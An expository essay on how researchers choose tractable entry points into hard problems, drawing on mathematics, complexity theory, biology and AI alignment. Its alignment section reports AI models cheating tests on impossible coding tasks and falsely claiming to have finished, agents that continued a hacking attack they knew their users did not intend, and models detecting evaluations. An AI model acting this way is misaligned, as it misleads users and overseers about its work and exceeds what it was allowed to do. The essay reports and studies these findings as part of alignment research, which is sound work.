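# How researchers choose tractable entry points into hard open problems such as AI alignment

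## What it means to choose an entry point into a hard problem

Some fields of research exist because of one large question that nobody yet knows how to answer. Biologists wondered how living things pass on their traits long before they had any method for finding out. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now want to know how to make very capable systems do what people intend. Because there is no known procedure for working on the large question directly, someone who joins such a field has to pick something smaller to work on, such as a special case, a simpler system, or a new way of putting the question.

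A few terms help describe this choice, and each can be illustrated with an example from genetics. The *central problem* is the large question a field exists to answer, which for genetics was how parents pass traits to their offspring. An *entry point* is the smaller problem, simpler system or framing that researchers work on first to make progress on the central problem, as James Watson and Francis Crick did when they looked for the structure of DNA. A *framing* is a way of stating a problem that determines what would count as a solution. Once biologists asked how a molecule could carry traits between generations, an answer had to include some way of copying the molecule. A problem is *tractable* when researchers can probably solve it with the methods, people and time available. The structure of DNA was tractable by the early 1950s because chemists knew the components of the molecule and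 crystallographers could photograph it with X-rays. A *stand-in* is a simpler or measurable system that researchers study in place of the one they care about. Geneticists used viruses that infect bacteria as stand-ins for animals because the viruses multiply in under an hour.

### Medawar and Hamming on which problems to attack

The British biologist Peter Medawar gave the idea its best-known phrase in *The Art of the Soluble* (1967), where he wrote that if politics is the art of the possible, "research is surely the art ...". Taylor (1991), in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, quotes his reasoning that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that a scientist's trade is solving problems, so good scientists "study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar accepted that, as a result, some of the most important problems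 in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research. A summary on the book's LibraryThing page presents the remark as his answer to the writer Arthur Koestler, who had complained that scientists avoid the big questions.

Medawar's rule is to rank problems by importance, then take the most important one that seems within reach. He did not mean this as permission to do easy work. Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Scientist* also quotes him as saying, "Dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers."

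Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, held that a problem is important when someone has a reasonable way to attack it, however large or small the consequences of solving it. In his talk *You and Your Research* (1986), he said that nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He did not consider these problems important "because we do not have an attack".

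The difference is partly one of wording, but it matters in a field that people enter because of the consequences. Under Hamming's definition alone, researchers would overlook a highly consequential problem until somebody happened to find an attack. His account of how good scientists work is more useful. They keep 10 to 20 problems in mind for which they are looking for an attack, and when a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else. He also warned of the opposite failure, which he saw in colleagues who became famous early. They would work only on great problems, and stopped planting "the little acorns from which the mighty oak trees grow". An entry point is a small problem of this kind, chosen because it could grow into something larger.

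Hamming drew his evidence from what he had seen at Los Alamos and Bell Labs, and from biographies and conversations. He said he once asked a table of chemists why they were not working on the important problems of their field. One of them thought about the question all summer and later became head of his department; Hamming never heard of the others again. A single case recalled afterwards cannot show that the question caused the chemist's success.

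*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) summarises interviews in which Misfeldt and Johansen found that mathematicians choose problems largely by personal interest, whether they think they can solve them, and what their community values. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) describes an earth scientist who set out to map and date the earliest volcanic rocks linked to Yellowstone. She justified the project by saying that such eruptions played a role in major extinctions and that the work suited her group's abilities. So researchers do weigh a problem's importance against their ability to solve it, but neither Medawar nor Hamming explained how to tell, before trying, which problems are within reach.

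### Working on an idea without believing it

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend framed that gap as a dilemma. Whether an idea deserves work depends on how well it will perform, and nobody can find that out without doing the work. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, a book on how scientists judge what to work on, traces the usual solution to a distinction the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1977. Scientists *accept* a theory when they treat it as if it were true, usually because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. They *pursue* a theory when they work on it, either by improving it or by using it in other research. They can pursue a theory without accepting it, and Laudan observed that they often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals".

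If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could gather the support it needed to compete, because a new theory has always had less testing than an established one. Philosophers call this the problem of innovation. Fischer gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when most research favoured stomach acid. Their theory was not yet acceptable, but it was well worth pursuing. Copernicus was in a similar position. He had no finished system to set against Ptolemy's, but he bet that a new start would achieve more than further repairs to the old astronomy.

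Such a bet can be rational. Suppose a researcher gives a new idea one chance in ten of being right and the standard view nine chances in ten. Another year on the standard view would add one decimal place to a known result, while a year on the new idea would probably show whether it is sound and would open a new field if it is. The year is then better spent on the new idea, even though the researcher thinks it is probably wrong.

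Researchers can also accept a result that leaves them little to pursue. Everyone accepted David Hilbert's results in the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, as an achievement, but they ended a research programme because they left little to do, whereas the structure of DNA was just as acceptable and started a field.

Philosophers use the word *pursuitworthiness* for the degree to which an idea, question or experiment deserves work, given its likely gains and costs. Fischer points out that it cannot just be a weaker version of the standard for belief, because the established theory would meet that weaker standard best too. Philosophers have therefore proposed several distinct signs of promise. Work can also be worth doing for a community but not for each of its members. A philosopher, for example, may think climate measurements are well worth making and still have no reason to make any.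 It is also normal for one person to alternate between working on two theories that contradict each other, though it would be odd to alternate between believing them. Hamming similarly recommended believing a theory enough to go ahead while doubting it enough to notice where it fails.

The distinction between pursuing an idea and accepting it applies to entry points because a simplified problem leaves out things that matter in the original. A researcher can work on the simplified problem for years without accepting that its solution will carry over. Researchers go wrong when they begin to assume that it will, and so mistake success on the simplified problem for success on the original.

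### Why AI alignment resists direct attack

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in 1960, before the problem had its current name, when he wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Modern systems make this difficult because developers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. Developers repeatedly adjust a system toward outputs that score well on some measure, and they hope that it has learned the intended aim and not some other way of scoring well.

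AI models sometimes act against their users' intentions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that developers published for models in use in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a more serious case from the same year, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, recognized that the attack was outside what their users intended but continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

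Researchers can already study failures like these. The central problem is harder because it concerns much more capable systems that do not exist yet. Models already outscore PhD-level experts on some biochemical benchmarks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). But researchers who worry about AI taking control from people do not yet have generally superhuman systems to align, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński point out in *Position* (2026). They experiment on current models and then have to judge how well the results will apply to more capable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found too little evidence to determine reliably whether or how the current abilities and tendencies of AI systems would scale into a loss of control.

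Success is also hard to check. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose wrong ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. The error slowed physics, but the field recovered. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that alignment lacks this safe way of correcting mistakes. Researchers cannot responsibly give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. They therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and studies of models deliberately given a flaw. They must then judge what these proxies imply about whether a system is aligned, and human judgement may be systematically wrong about that.

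Models can now often detect that they are being tested, which Casper and colleagues give as one reason to trust test results less. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing a research direction among the hard-to-check tasks, so choosing an entry point is difficult in the same way as the problem it is meant to help solve. Their argument is about research done by AI agents and is supported by examples, but they do not measure how often such choices go wrong.

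Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. For any use of the word "alignment", Jha and colleagues ask what is being aligned and to what. They find three main answers.

| Concept | What is to be aligned | Aligned to what | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour on particular tasks | What developers intend | A model that gives false answers to factual questions |
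| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people use them in society | An outside moral or social standard | A recommender that wins clicks as designed and polarises its users |
| Takeover avoidance | The aims of future, very capable systems | Aims that do not lead to a takeover | A system that hides its objective until people can no longer stop it |

Takeover avoidance, social judiciousness and task reliability can conflict. Making a model less prone to invent facts is progress to someone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and competence makes a hostile system dangerous. Training a model until its written reasoning no longer looks objectionable improves its measured behaviour but may also teach it to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects avoid the conflict: filtering training data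 may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness while barely reducing the abilities that matter for task reliability. They leave it to experiments to determine how often the conflicts arise in practice.

The disagreement is partly about facts, since almost nobody wants an AI takeover and those who give it low priority mostly think it implausible. It is also partly social. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the takeover tradition to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its citation analysis found that the AI safety and AI ethics communities each cite mostly their own work.

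Großmann goes further and argues that alignment cannot be solved at all, because human values provide no single stable target, no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet a target in every situation, and individually aligned systems can still do harm together. The certification results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that alignment can be solved once and for all, but it does not settle which narrower versions are worth solving.

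Experts can agree that a line of work is worth pursuing even when they disagree about what would count as solving the central problem. Casper and colleagues report a high level of expert agreement on research priorities across companies, countries and institutions, though these experts had come together to look for agreement.

### The order of the decisions

Researchers need to come up with several candidate entry points before judging any of them, because the first idea looks good when it has no competition. Mathematicians have the most explicit techniques for generating candidates, and biologists have the longest experience with simpler systems. To judge the candidates, researchers ask what they would learn from success and whether the available people, tools and money could achieve it. Most candidates have several parts, so they then have to decide which part to work on first. As they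 work, they need to keep checking that the chosen problem still bears on the central one, because a substitute problem can keep yielding results long after it stops being informative. Collectively, the researchers in a field also have to decide how to divide their effort among entry points without knowing which will succeed.

The order is more logical than chronological. In *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, many experts described settling on a framing before or while deciding on their goals.

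## How mathematicians replace a problem they cannot attack

George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician who taught at Stanford, wrote *How to Solve It* (1945) for students who were stuck. Much of his advice is that if you cannot solve a problem, you should find a related one that you can solve. He described several ways of finding one, and a reader can try four of them on the problem of adding up the first hundred odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199.

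To *specialise* is to try a smaller case. The first two odd numbers add up to 4, the first three to 9 and the first four to 16. These are the squares of 2, 3 and 4, so the first 100 odd numbers probably add up to $100^2$, or 10,000, though a few small cases cannot prove it.

To *generalise* is to ask a broader question than the original, in this case what the first $n$ odd numbers add up to for any $n$. The broader question is easier to answer. If the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, then adding the next one, $2n + 1$, gives $n^2 + 2n + 1$, which is $(n+1)^2$. The pattern holds for $n = 1$, and whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, so it holds for 100. Pólya called this the inventor's paradox: "The more ambitious plan may have more chances of success."

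Someone who misses that argument can *drop a condition*, as alignment theorists do when they assume unlimited computing power. Dropping the condition that the numbers be odd leaves the sum of all the whole numbers from 1 to 200. These form a hundred pairs that each add up to 201 (1 + 200, 2 + 199 and so on), so the total is 20,100. Getting back to the original sum takes an *auxiliary problem*, a problem worth solving only because it helps solve another. Here the auxiliary problem is to add the even numbers from 2 to 200. Their sum is twice the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, or 10,100, and subtracting it from 20,100 leaves 10,000.

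Pólya also distinguished between more and less ambitious problems. One problem is more ambitious than another if solving it would fully solve the other, but not the reverse. A researcher who switches to a more ambitious problem has more to prove, but a solution will also solve the original. Switching to a less ambitious problem leaves less to prove, though solving it may contribute nothing to the original.

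### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. For three centuries mathematicians mostly worked on special cases. Fermat proved the case $n = 4$ himself, and Leonhard Euler later gave a nearly complete proof for $n = 3$. Every other exponent is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so only the primes from 5 upwards remained. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to prove the claim for every exponent up to four million, but infinitely many remained.

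The way out was to move up. In 1984 the German mathematician Gerhard Frey asked what else would have to exist if Fermat were wrong. Suppose that $a^p + b^p = c^p$ for some prime $p$ of at least 5. Frey used these numbers to write down the equation

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

This is an elliptic curve, meaning roughly that $y^2$ equals a cubic expression in $x$ with three different roots. Its roots are 0, $a^p$ and $-b^p$, and the distances between them are $a^p$, $b^p$ and $a^p + b^p = c^p$, which are all perfect $p$-th powers. Frey suspected that a curve this unusual would violate a conjecture about elliptic curves in general.

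That conjecture goes back to the Japanese mathematicians Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura in the 1950s, and a small example gives the idea. Take the elliptic curve $y^2 + y = x^3 - x^2$ and look for solutions using only remainders after division by a prime. With remainders modulo 2 there are four pairs $(x, y)$ that work. There are also four modulo 3 and four modulo 5. Subtracting the number of solutions from the prime gives −2, −1 and 1. Now take an apparently unrelated object, the infinite product

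$$q(1-q)^2(1-q^{11})^2(1-q^2)^2(1-q^{22})^2(1-q^3)^2(1-q^{33})^2\cdots$$

The product's expansion begins $q - 2q^2 - q^3 + 2q^4 + q^5$, and the coefficients of $q^2$, $q^3$ and $q^5$ are −2, −1 and 1. The match continues for every prime. The product is a *modular form*, a function with exceptional symmetry, and a curve that matches a modular form in this way is called *modular*. Taniyama and Shimura's conjecture, in its later form, was that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

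Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what Frey's argument still lacked, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. Ribet showed that if Frey's curve were modular, one could replace its modular form with a much simpler one, of a type already known not to exist. Frey's curve therefore cannot be modular. If all curves of its kind are modular, then Frey's curve does not exist, and neither does a counterexample to Fermat. Frey's curve is also *semistable*, meaning that it meets a technical condition on how a curve behaves modulo each prime, so proving the conjecture for semistable curves would be enough.

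Even so, Ribet later recalled that he, like most of his colleagues, thought the conjecture was completely out of reach. Andrew Wiles disagreed, and began work on it when he heard of Ribet's theorem. Elliptic curves gave him much more structure to work with than Fermat's equation did. The points on such a curve can be added together, and the points that give zero when three copies are added contain a small part of the information about the curve. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell already matched that part to a modular form. Wiles set out to prove that, under suitable conditions, a match for this part implies a match for the whole curve. For curves where this approach did not work with the number 3, he used 5 instead.

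In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of the semistable case of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which implies Fermat's Last Theorem. A referee found a gap, and Wiles closed it in September 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor. Taylor and three other mathematicians finished proving the full conjecture in 2001.

The replacement also meant that a failed attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem could still produce a useful result. Number theorists wanted to know which elliptic curves are modular for reasons unrelated to Fermat, whereas proving the theorem for another few thousand exponents would have interested almost nobody.

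### Local smoothing, restriction and Kakeya

Analysts who study waves spent several decades working from a strong conjecture down to its weakest consequence, the *Kakeya conjecture*, which grew out of a question about needles. In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle can be turned around in, and Abram Besicovitch showed that it can be as small as one likes. Besicovitch also found sets that have zero area yet contain a unit segment pointing in every direction. According to the conjecture, such sets are still large in the sense that in $n$-dimensional space they must have dimension $n$, on a scale that also allows fractional dimensions.

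Elias Stein's *restriction conjecture*, from the 1960s, is about how strongly waves can pile up when they share a wavelength but travel in different directions. A wave can focus very sharply at one moment, but under Christopher Sogge's *local smoothing conjecture*, from 1991, its focusing is much milder when averaged over an interval of time.

A wave with a narrow range of directions stays for a while inside a long thin tube, which is a thickened needle. If Kakeya's conjecture were false, an analyst could pack tubes pointing in all directions into an unusually small space and send a wave down each of them. The waves would pile up more than Stein's restriction conjecture allows, so the restriction conjecture implies Kakeya's. Local smoothing implies the restriction conjecture by a longer argument, so it is the strongest of the three.

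Working on Kakeya first seemed sensible because it involves only geometry, not waves, and a counterexample would also have disproved the other two conjectures. In the plane, mathematicians even proved the three conjectures in the expected order. Roy Davies proved Kakeya in 1971, other analysts settled restriction at around the same time, and Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in 2019.

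The Kakeya conjecture was much harder in three dimensions. Some researchers replaced ordinary space with a finite grid of points that has its own arithmetic. In 2008 Zeev Dvir proved the grid version in a few pages using polynomials. His proof did not carry over to ordinary space, but Guth and others adapted the method and improved the known bounds on restriction. Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional conjecture in 2025.

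In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, and with it the restriction and Kakeya conjectures in every dimension. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it called its manuscripts "best understood as a form of raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key step was constructing a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version checked by the proof assistant Lean a day later.

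The strongest conjecture, local smoothing, was proved in all dimensions at once, when human mathematicians had proved the weakest, Kakeya, only up to dimension three. A weak consequence is still a useful test. If Kakeya had been false, studying it would have been the quickest way to learn that local smoothing was false too.

The weakest statement may not be the easiest to prove. In principle, Kakeya cannot be harder than local smoothing, since any proof of local smoothing also proves Kakeya. But someone who works only with needles has given up the wave equation and anything that a cleverly chosen auxiliary equation could exploit. This looks like Pólya's inventor's paradox on a large scale.

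This is only one case, though, and in the plane the order was reversed. It also doesn't show that the work on Kakeya was wasted, because the models presumably learned from the literature that work produced. A modest conclusion is that researchers should spend some effort on their field's strongest conjecture while they work up from the weakest.

### Barrier results and P versus NP

When mathematicians cannot find a promising replacement problem, it helps to know which methods to stop trying. A *barrier result* is a proof that a class of methods cannot solve a given problem. The best-known barrier results concern P versus NP, the main open question in theoretical computer science.

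P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. In SAT, the standard example, the input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Checking one choice is quick, but $n$ variables allow $2^n$ choices. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that a fast algorithm for a problem like SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P and NP are different.

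The oldest barrier is *relativization*. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an oracle, a black box that answers one kind of question in a single step. They constructed one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which P and NP differ. Many arguments about computation don't depend on how programs work internally, so they remain valid with any oracle attached. No such argument can settle P versus NP, because its conclusion would have to hold with both oracles. This rules out relying on diagonalization alone, the method Alan Turing used to show that some problems have no algorithm.

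Researchers then looked inside the computation, at circuits built from logic gates. To prove that a particular function needs a large circuit, they would show that it has a property that no function computed by a small circuit has. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out that most random functions also have the properties used in these proofs, and that a computer can test for those properties fairly quickly when given a function's complete table of values. They called such arguments *natural proofs*. But cryptographers need small circuits whose output nobody can tell from random, and a natural proof that NP problems need large circuits would provide a test that tells the two apart. If strong cryptography of this kind is possible, then natural proofs cannot separate P from NP.

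*Algebrization* is a barrier to one of the techniques that get around relativization. Around 1990, theorists learned to replace a logical formula with a polynomial that agrees with it on 0 and 1, and to evaluate the polynomial at other numbers. They used this technique to prove IP = PSPACE, a theorem about which statements a powerful prover can convince a weak checker to accept. Lance Fortnow mentions the result in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) as a proof that does not relativize. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracles to polynomials in the same way and showed that the technique cannot settle P versus NP by itself either.

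Researchers can use these results to rule out proof ideas early. They can drop an idea if the proof would still hold relative to every oracle, or if it depends on a property that is both common and easy to test. Ryan Williams took a less direct route in 2010. He showed that a slightly faster algorithm for analysing certain circuits would imply that those circuits cannot solve some very hard problems, and then he found one. His result avoided the known barriers, but it is still a long way from resolving P versus NP.

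The barriers do not point to a method that would work, and AI has not found one yet. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow noted that these were under 10% of the problems the company had tried, and that nothing in the release brought P versus NP closer to a solution. A month later, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that he still believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own, and that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

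### Assuming that problems are hard

Without a proof that P differs from NP, nobody can prove outright that SAT takes a long time, or that the best-known algorithms for many everyday problems are close to optimal. Fortnow described the usual workaround in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). Researchers assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and use those assumptions to prove that others are hard too. Many of these proofs relied on four assumptions, and AI models refuted all four in October 2026.

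| Hypothesis | What researchers assumed | What the new algorithms achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Deciding whether three of $n$ integers add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps | $n^{1.9992}$ |
| All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) | Finding the shortest route between every two of $n$ points in a network takes about $n^3$ steps | $n^{2.9995}$ |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | SAT with three variables per clause takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c > 0$ | $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every $c$ |
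| Strong ETH (SETH) | As the number of variables allowed per clause grows, the time needed gets arbitrarily close to $2^n$ | The same bound as for ETH, for any fixed number of variables per clause |

A *reduction* is a recipe that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B is too.

In 2005, Williams found a short reduction from SAT to the *orthogonal vectors* problem. It splits the $n$ variables of a SAT formula into two halves and lists the roughly $2^{n/2}$ ways to set the variables in each half. Each setting becomes a row with one digit per clause, 0 if the setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their rows never have a 1 in the same place. Finding such a pair of rows is the orthogonal vectors problem. With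 $N$ rows in each list, comparing every pair takes about $N^2$ steps, which is about $2^n$. An algorithm that needed only $N^{1.9}$ steps would solve the formula in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps, which the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) rules out.

The evidence for the hypotheses was thinner than their influence suggests. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why he believed them. Besides his own hunch, he had two reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people had failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT, and such an algorithm would solve every other problem in NP. For 3SUM, APSP and ETH, he had only the failed attempts to find faster algorithms. He wanted a result like the Cook-Levin theorem to support them but doubted that one was possible.

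Even so, they influenced what people worked on. Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026) write in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* that the 3SUM hypothesis is a long-standing barrier, and that researchers responded by spending the past decade on versions of 3SUM where a computer can prepare some of the data in advance.

The attack on 3SUM and shortest paths went through a problem to which both reduce, that of deciding, for each edge of a sparse network, whether it is part of a triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) recall in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that many in the field had come to see this triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard. Anthropic's model Claude found a faster algorithm for a lopsided version, in which one of the three groups of points is much smaller than the others. This version amounts to multiplying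 two long, thin matrices when only a few entries of the product matter.

Fast multiplication methods normally compute every entry of the product. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks a large product into smaller and smaller ones. It skips the branches that lead only to unwanted entries. The saving depends on special features of an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other identities and failed. Slight modifications of the old hardness reductions then turned the faster algorithm for the triangle problem into faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

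The gains are tiny. The new 3SUM algorithm improves on $n^2$ by a factor of $n^{0.0008}$, which reaches 2 only when $n$ is $2^{1250}$, a number with 377 digits. The constants hidden in the bound are also enormous. But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, however small.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed SAT among the problems that seemed different enough to need other techniques, and AI models found such techniques before the month was over. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and therefore also the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which implies ETH. Anthropic also had a refutation. According to its *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input,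 writing 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process.

None of this helps solve real SAT problems. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What survives without the assumptions

The reductions still hold because they never depended on the hypotheses. In *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams had proved that either shortest paths and a group of related problems all have algorithms faster than $n^3$ by a fixed power, or none do. The theorem now implies that they all do. The speed-up also applies to the standard problem of comparing two labelled trees, which biologists use to compare RNA structures.

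For this reason Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome a great success for their field. That is fair for problems that reduce to 3SUM or shortest paths, but less fair for problems where the reduction runs only the other way. For example, finding three points on a line among $n$ points in the plane is at least as hard as 3SUM. The new algorithm does not speed it up, and nobody now has a good reason to think a much faster algorithm is impossible. Orthogonal vectors is in a similar position, as are the many results that followed from ETH. Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false. Those consequences are open questions again.

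Lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm also still hold. An algorithm for 3SUM that may only compare simple combinations of three input numbers needs on the order of $n^2$ comparisons. The new algorithm does not contradict this because it is not limited to such comparisons.

P versus NP remains open because ETH was the stronger claim. ETH implies that P and NP are different, but its failure doesn't imply that they are equal. The new SAT algorithm still takes far longer than any fixed power of $n$. It doesn't improve on known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem either, because translating that problem into SAT creates too many extra variables. The barrier results, including natural proofs, also still hold, because the cryptography they rely on needs a much weaker hardness assumption than ETH.

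Researchers who want to keep proving conditional results now need new assumptions. Gasarch suggests $n^{1.5}$ as the new limit for 3SUM and $n^{2.5}$ for shortest paths for now, since AI may beat these too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest assuming that the triangle problem is still hard when its three groups of points are about equal in size. Their algorithm does not speed up that version, and several existing reductions lead to it.

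## Studying a simpler system in place of the hard one

Biologists who want to learn about people can study a simpler organism, such as a worm, in which a hard question is easier to answer. They then have to argue that the answer also holds in people, because they have no proof that it does. A reduction in computer science does include such a proof, showing that an algorithm for one problem will also work on another. AI researchers once used chess as a simpler system, and alignment researchers now use models that they have deliberately misaligned.

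Biologists usually credit the idea to the Danish physiologist August Krogh, who said in a 1929 lecture that "for a large number of problems there will be some animal of choice". Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *‘Extreme’ organisms and the problem of generalization*, retell his example of a tortoise that his teacher Christian Bohr used because its windpipe divides high in the neck. In most animals with lungs the windpipe divides low down, which makes it hard to measure the air from each lung separately. Together with experiments on frogs, the tortoise work helped Krogh and his wife Marie show that gases pass between lungs and blood by diffusion alone.

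The squid was useful for studying nerves because it has an unusually thick nerve fibre, wide enough to put an electrode inside. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out how a nerve impulse travels, and human nerves turned out to work in much the same way.

The American sociologist Robert Merton extended the idea beyond animals. He used the term *strategic research materials* for places, objects or events that show a phenomenon so clearly and accessibly that researchers can make progress on a problem where they had been stuck. Identical twins raised in different homes are an example, because they share their genes but not their upbringing.

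Ankeny and Leonelli (2010) describe model organisms as species that biologists study in the hope that the results will apply to others, particularly more complex ones. The US National Institutes of Health's official list had thirteen, including the mouse, the zebrafish and the fruit fly. An animal chosen on Krogh's principle may represent many species or only its own, so Green and colleagues treat the principle as a rule of thumb for finding a place to start, and rely on further experiments to test how widely the answer applies.

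A badly chosen organism can mislead researchers for years. Burian (1993), in *How the Choice of Experimental Organism Matters*, recalls that Gregor Mendel found his laws of inheritance in peas and then tried to confirm them in hawkweed. The hawkweed did not follow them, because it usually makes seeds without fertilisation. Hugo de Vries's evening primroses misled him in the opposite way, by seeming to confirm his belief that new species arise in sudden jumps. They did so only because their chromosomes are abnormal, and neither man could have known in advance that his plant was unusual.

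### Viruses that infect bacteria

Max Delbrück was a theoretical physicist in Berlin who became interested in biology through a lecture Niels Bohr gave in 1932. He and two colleagues concluded from radiation experiments that genes were probably large, stable molecules. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology to learn genetics from the leading researchers on fruit flies, but he did not get far. In *How It Was*, he remembered that every fly's genotype was "about a mile long" and that the terminology alone would have taken him weeks.

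Delbrück then learned that Emory Ellis, who worked in the same building, was studying *bacteriophages*, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Ellis had isolated one from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. When he put a few virus particles on a plate covered with bacteria, each one cleared a hole about a millimetre wide by the next morning, so anyone could count the viruses by counting the holes. Delbrück called this beyond his "wildest dreams of doing simple experiments on something like atoms in biology", and he stopped working on fruit flies. He wanted to know how living things reproduce at the most basic level, and phages suited that question because they do little except reproduce.

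Ellis went back to cancer research after a year because his fellowship required it. But Delbrück soon had other collaborators, including Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey, and in 1945 they began training newcomers in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Historians call this network the phage group.

Many biologists at the time doubted that bacteria had genes. Bacteria appeared to have no sex and no chromosomes, and they seemed to pass on traits acquired during their lives. For example, if a researcher adds a virus to a billion bacteria, nearly all die, but a few survive and all their descendants can resist that virus. It looked as if contact with the virus had made the survivors resistant. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) tested this idea against the alternative that a few bacteria had mutated before the virus arrived.

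They could not look for resistant bacteria beforehand, because the only way to recognise one was to expose it to the virus. Luria tried to measure how the proportion of resistant bacteria changed as a culture grew, but his numbers varied wildly from day to day. At a faculty dance in February 1943, he watched a colleague lose dime after dime in a slot machine and then hit the jackpot, and he realised that he could use the variation itself to answer the question.

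If the virus causes the resistance, each bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. When Luria grows many separate cultures and adds the virus to each, the number of survivors should then vary from culture to culture only by chance. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, should be about equal to the mean.

Now suppose that resistance comes from mutations that happened before the virus arrived. A bacterium that mutated just before the virus arrived leaves one survivor, but a bacterium that mutated ten divisions earlier leaves $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Most cultures will have few survivors or none, a few will have a very large number, and the variance in survivors across cultures will be far larger than the mean.

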